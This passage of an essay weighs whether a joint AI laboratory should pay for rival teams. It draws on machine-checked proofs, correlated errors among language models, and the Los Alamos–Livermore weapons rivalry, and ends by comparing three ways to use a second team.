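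The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, went through a fuller version of this process. Levent Alpöge released the proof, 17 million lines of Lean code, on 20 November 2026. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file. Two separate tools confirmed that the file proved Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers accepted the reasoning.

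So only the checkers were duplicated. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains the hope that a bug in one checker will not also be in another. Knight and Leveson's 27 missile programs are a reason not to rely on that too heavily, and in 2026 powerful AI models helped people find a spate of bugs in Lean's official checker and several others. Breitner's answer was to write a checker and prove mathematically that it works. An online collection now has 36 checkers, and running one more costs very little compared with paying a second team to find another proof.

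A judgement that a model is safe has no such checker. To build one, somebody would first have to define exactly what "safe" means in every situation the model might meet. The companies' attempts are still far from that. The 300,000 scenarios exposed contradictions and ambiguities in the specification the researchers assessed, which sets out how a model should behave. Evaluators can only test a sample of situations and estimate the rest, so, like physicists, they can be misled by bad luck or a faulty method.

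This suggests that a joint AI laboratory should pay for a second team mainly where results depend on somebody's judgement. One team is enough for results that a computer can check, such as proofs and programs with strict tests.

### Mistakes that models have in common

A second opinion is useful only if it can differ from the first. Researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, usually by giving them multiple-choice questions and checking whether two models that are both wrong picked the same answer.

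*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. This is discouraging for a joint laboratory, because its two teams would be the same developer and would both be trying to make their models accurate. If they saved compute by starting from one trained model, they would also share an architecture. The result suggests that as models improve, their remaining errors become more alike.

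*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) shows how much shared errors can matter. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were unrelated, a majority would be right on more than 99 per cent.

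Yet at least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Voting often lost that answer because the models that had it were outnumbered. A safety team could instead have a person check every question on which the models disagree. On this test, all 15 models could have agreed on a wrong answer for at most 1.6 per cent of the questions. This method would raise a great many false alarms, since 15 models will often disagree about questions that most of them have answered correctly. Physicists also treat disagreement between two detectors as a reason to investigate, as they did when DØ failed to see CDF's bump.

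Models sometimes give the same wrong answer because the test is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models and more than 12,000 questions, 160 of which every model got wrong. If the models had been guessing, about 23 per cent of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer to such a question. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 chose the same wrong answer. In at least some of these cases, the test was flawed. The 87 per cent figure for Colombian law may also include a few such cases.

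None of these studies measured dangerous behaviour, so they cannot show how strongly two safety teams' mistakes would be correlated. They apply most directly where evaluators use a language model to grade another model's answers, as OpenAI did in 2025. If two evaluation teams used the same grader, both would inherit its mistakes, even if they worked separately. A laboratory could require the teams to use graders from different developers and to grade a sample of answers by hand, which seems an easy way to make them somewhat more independent.

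### Los Alamos and Livermore

UA1's false claim to have found the top quark stood for four years, but it could be withdrawn and did little harm beyond wasting some physicists' time. An AI laboratory cannot undo the damage a dangerous model has already caused, or recall a model's weights from a thief. A second team building models is therefore a second possible source of harm. If the two teams' risks are equal and independent, adding the second team nearly doubles the chance of a disaster, so the rivalry would have to halve each team's risk to cancel out the increase.

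The closest precedent is probably the American nuclear weapons programme, in which one government has paid two laboratories to design the same dangerous technology. Los Alamos built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In 1952 the physicist Ernest Lawrence assembled a group of young scientists at Livermore in California to design radically different weapons. According to Sybil Francis, a policy researcher who had studied the programme's history, this "second lab" was meant to compete with Los Alamos and create new ideas (cited in Markoff, 2011, *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race*).

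The government duplicated only part of the work. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), Los Alamos and Livermore both design the nuclear part of a warhead, while a third laboratory, Sandia, handles the other components, such as the radar and the fuze. Engineers could test Sandia's components much more extensively than the nuclear part. The National Academies do not give this as the reason for the division, but it fits the idea that rivals are most useful where tests can answer the fewest questions.

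Livermore did produce new ideas. The Navy wanted a warhead small enough for a submarine-launched missile, less than a tenth of the size of any existing weapon of its kind. Livermore designed the W47, which the Navy deployed on the first Polaris missiles in 1960. Los Alamos National Laboratory calls the W47 a turning point in weapon design, which is fairly good evidence because it comes from a competitor.

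The claim that rivalry brought the hydrogen bomb sooner is weaker. Washington Monthly attributes it to historians without naming them. Livermore opened in 1952, only months before Los Alamos carried out the Mike test of the hydrogen bomb, so it can hardly have contributed much. The American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* (2026) recounts that the Los Alamos director, Norris Bradbury, had refused to let Edward Teller, one of the design's two inventors, run the engineering for that test. The prospect of a competitor may have spurred Los Alamos on earlier, as the threat of losing Rubbia to Fermilab spurred CERN, but that would need separate evidence.

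The two laboratories also reviewed each other's work, sometimes bitterly and in public. Teller said of one dispute in the 1970s that the laboratories needed each other "to keep each other honest". But at the end of the Cold War, Livermore's scientists concluded that the Los Alamos design for the W88 warhead was unsafe and advised against building it, and Washington Monthly reports that they were mistaken. One false alarm is not enough to judge the reviews by, and any reviewer strict enough to be useful will raise some. But if each of two AI safety teams wrongly objects to 5 per cent of safe models and their errors are unrelated, at least one team will object to almost 10 per cent of safe models.

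The more serious worry is that a second laboratory leads to more weapons. In *Warhead politics*, a doctoral thesis on Livermore, Francis (1995) asks why Livermore and Los Alamos developed such different strategies when their missions were essentially identical. The pressures Francis identifies include military demand, support in Congress for competition, an informal rule against duplicating work, and Livermore's position as the newcomer. Livermore therefore seems to have been unable to justify its budget by repeating Los Alamos's work, as CMS can by repeating ATLAS's. It had to offer the armed forces something new, and its great success, the W47 warhead, was also a step in the arms race.

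The pattern may have continued after the Cold War. Slate's *A Nuclear Family Rivalry* describes a plan under President George W. Bush for the laboratories to compete to design a new warhead while the country was reducing its arsenal. By one account, the new design was necessary because of problems with a Los Alamos warhead, the W76; by another, it was the idea of a former Los Alamos director. A reviewer who also builds weapons can gain from finding a fault in an existing one, because he may get to design the replacement.

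It is hard to establish how much the rivalry added to the arms race. The Soviet Union was building weapons too, and the armed forces would have wanted smaller warheads even with only one laboratory to design them. The sources also disagree about what counts as a benefit. Washington Monthly treats getting the hydrogen bomb sooner as an advantage because it provided an earlier deterrent. People who join MacAskill in wanting an AI project that can slow down would count the same gain in speed as a drawback.

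### Three ways to use a second team

A joint AI laboratory could set up two full teams of builders, set up one team of builders and a rival team that evaluates their models, or leave building the most powerful models to others and run parallel teams on safety research. The table compares these three options, using the sixfold rate of algorithmic progress and assuming, for illustration, that the evaluation team gets a tenth of the compute.

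| | Two builders | One builder and rival evaluators | Parallel safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay from sharing compute | 4.6 months or more | About three weeks | None, as there is no large model to train |
| What the teams can check | Each other's methods | The same model | The same research question |
| Added danger | A second source of powerful models | More people with access to the weights | Little |
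| Closest precedent | Los Alamos and Livermore | The OpenAI–Anthropic tests of 2025 | ATLAS and CMS |

If the main aim is variety, having two teams build systems is the best choice, since nobody knows which approach to AI will turn out to be safest. But most of that benefit comes early, so the laboratory could follow Nelson's advice and let two teams compete with small models, then choose between them before the expensive training run, as CERN chose among four designs for the LHC. The losing team could become the evaluators, since its members would have recent experience of building a similar system, which outside examiners often lack. They might be too eager to find fault with the winner's model, but a laboratory can manage that more easily than evaluators who are reluctant to criticize.

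Rival evaluators would reproduce more of what made the second detector useful, because they and the builder's testers would examine the same model. They would need better conditions than OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other in 2025. The evaluators should have the weights and training records, not only the public interface, and should settle their tests and pass marks before seeing any results. They should report before the laboratory releases the model and be able to delay the release. The builder's managers should not control their budget. Even then, the evaluators could examine only what the builder had already made. A model can do harm inside the laboratory before it is finished, so they would also have to test it during training.

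Parallel safety research is closest to particle physics, because it produces claims about the world. Two teams could, for instance, test whether a method reliably detects deception in a given model, using separate code and data, and publish on the same day. If one team was wrong, it could withdraw its paper. Even a laboratory the size of EFAI could probably afford this. But its teams would need access to other organizations' powerful models, and the companies that built them could ignore the results.
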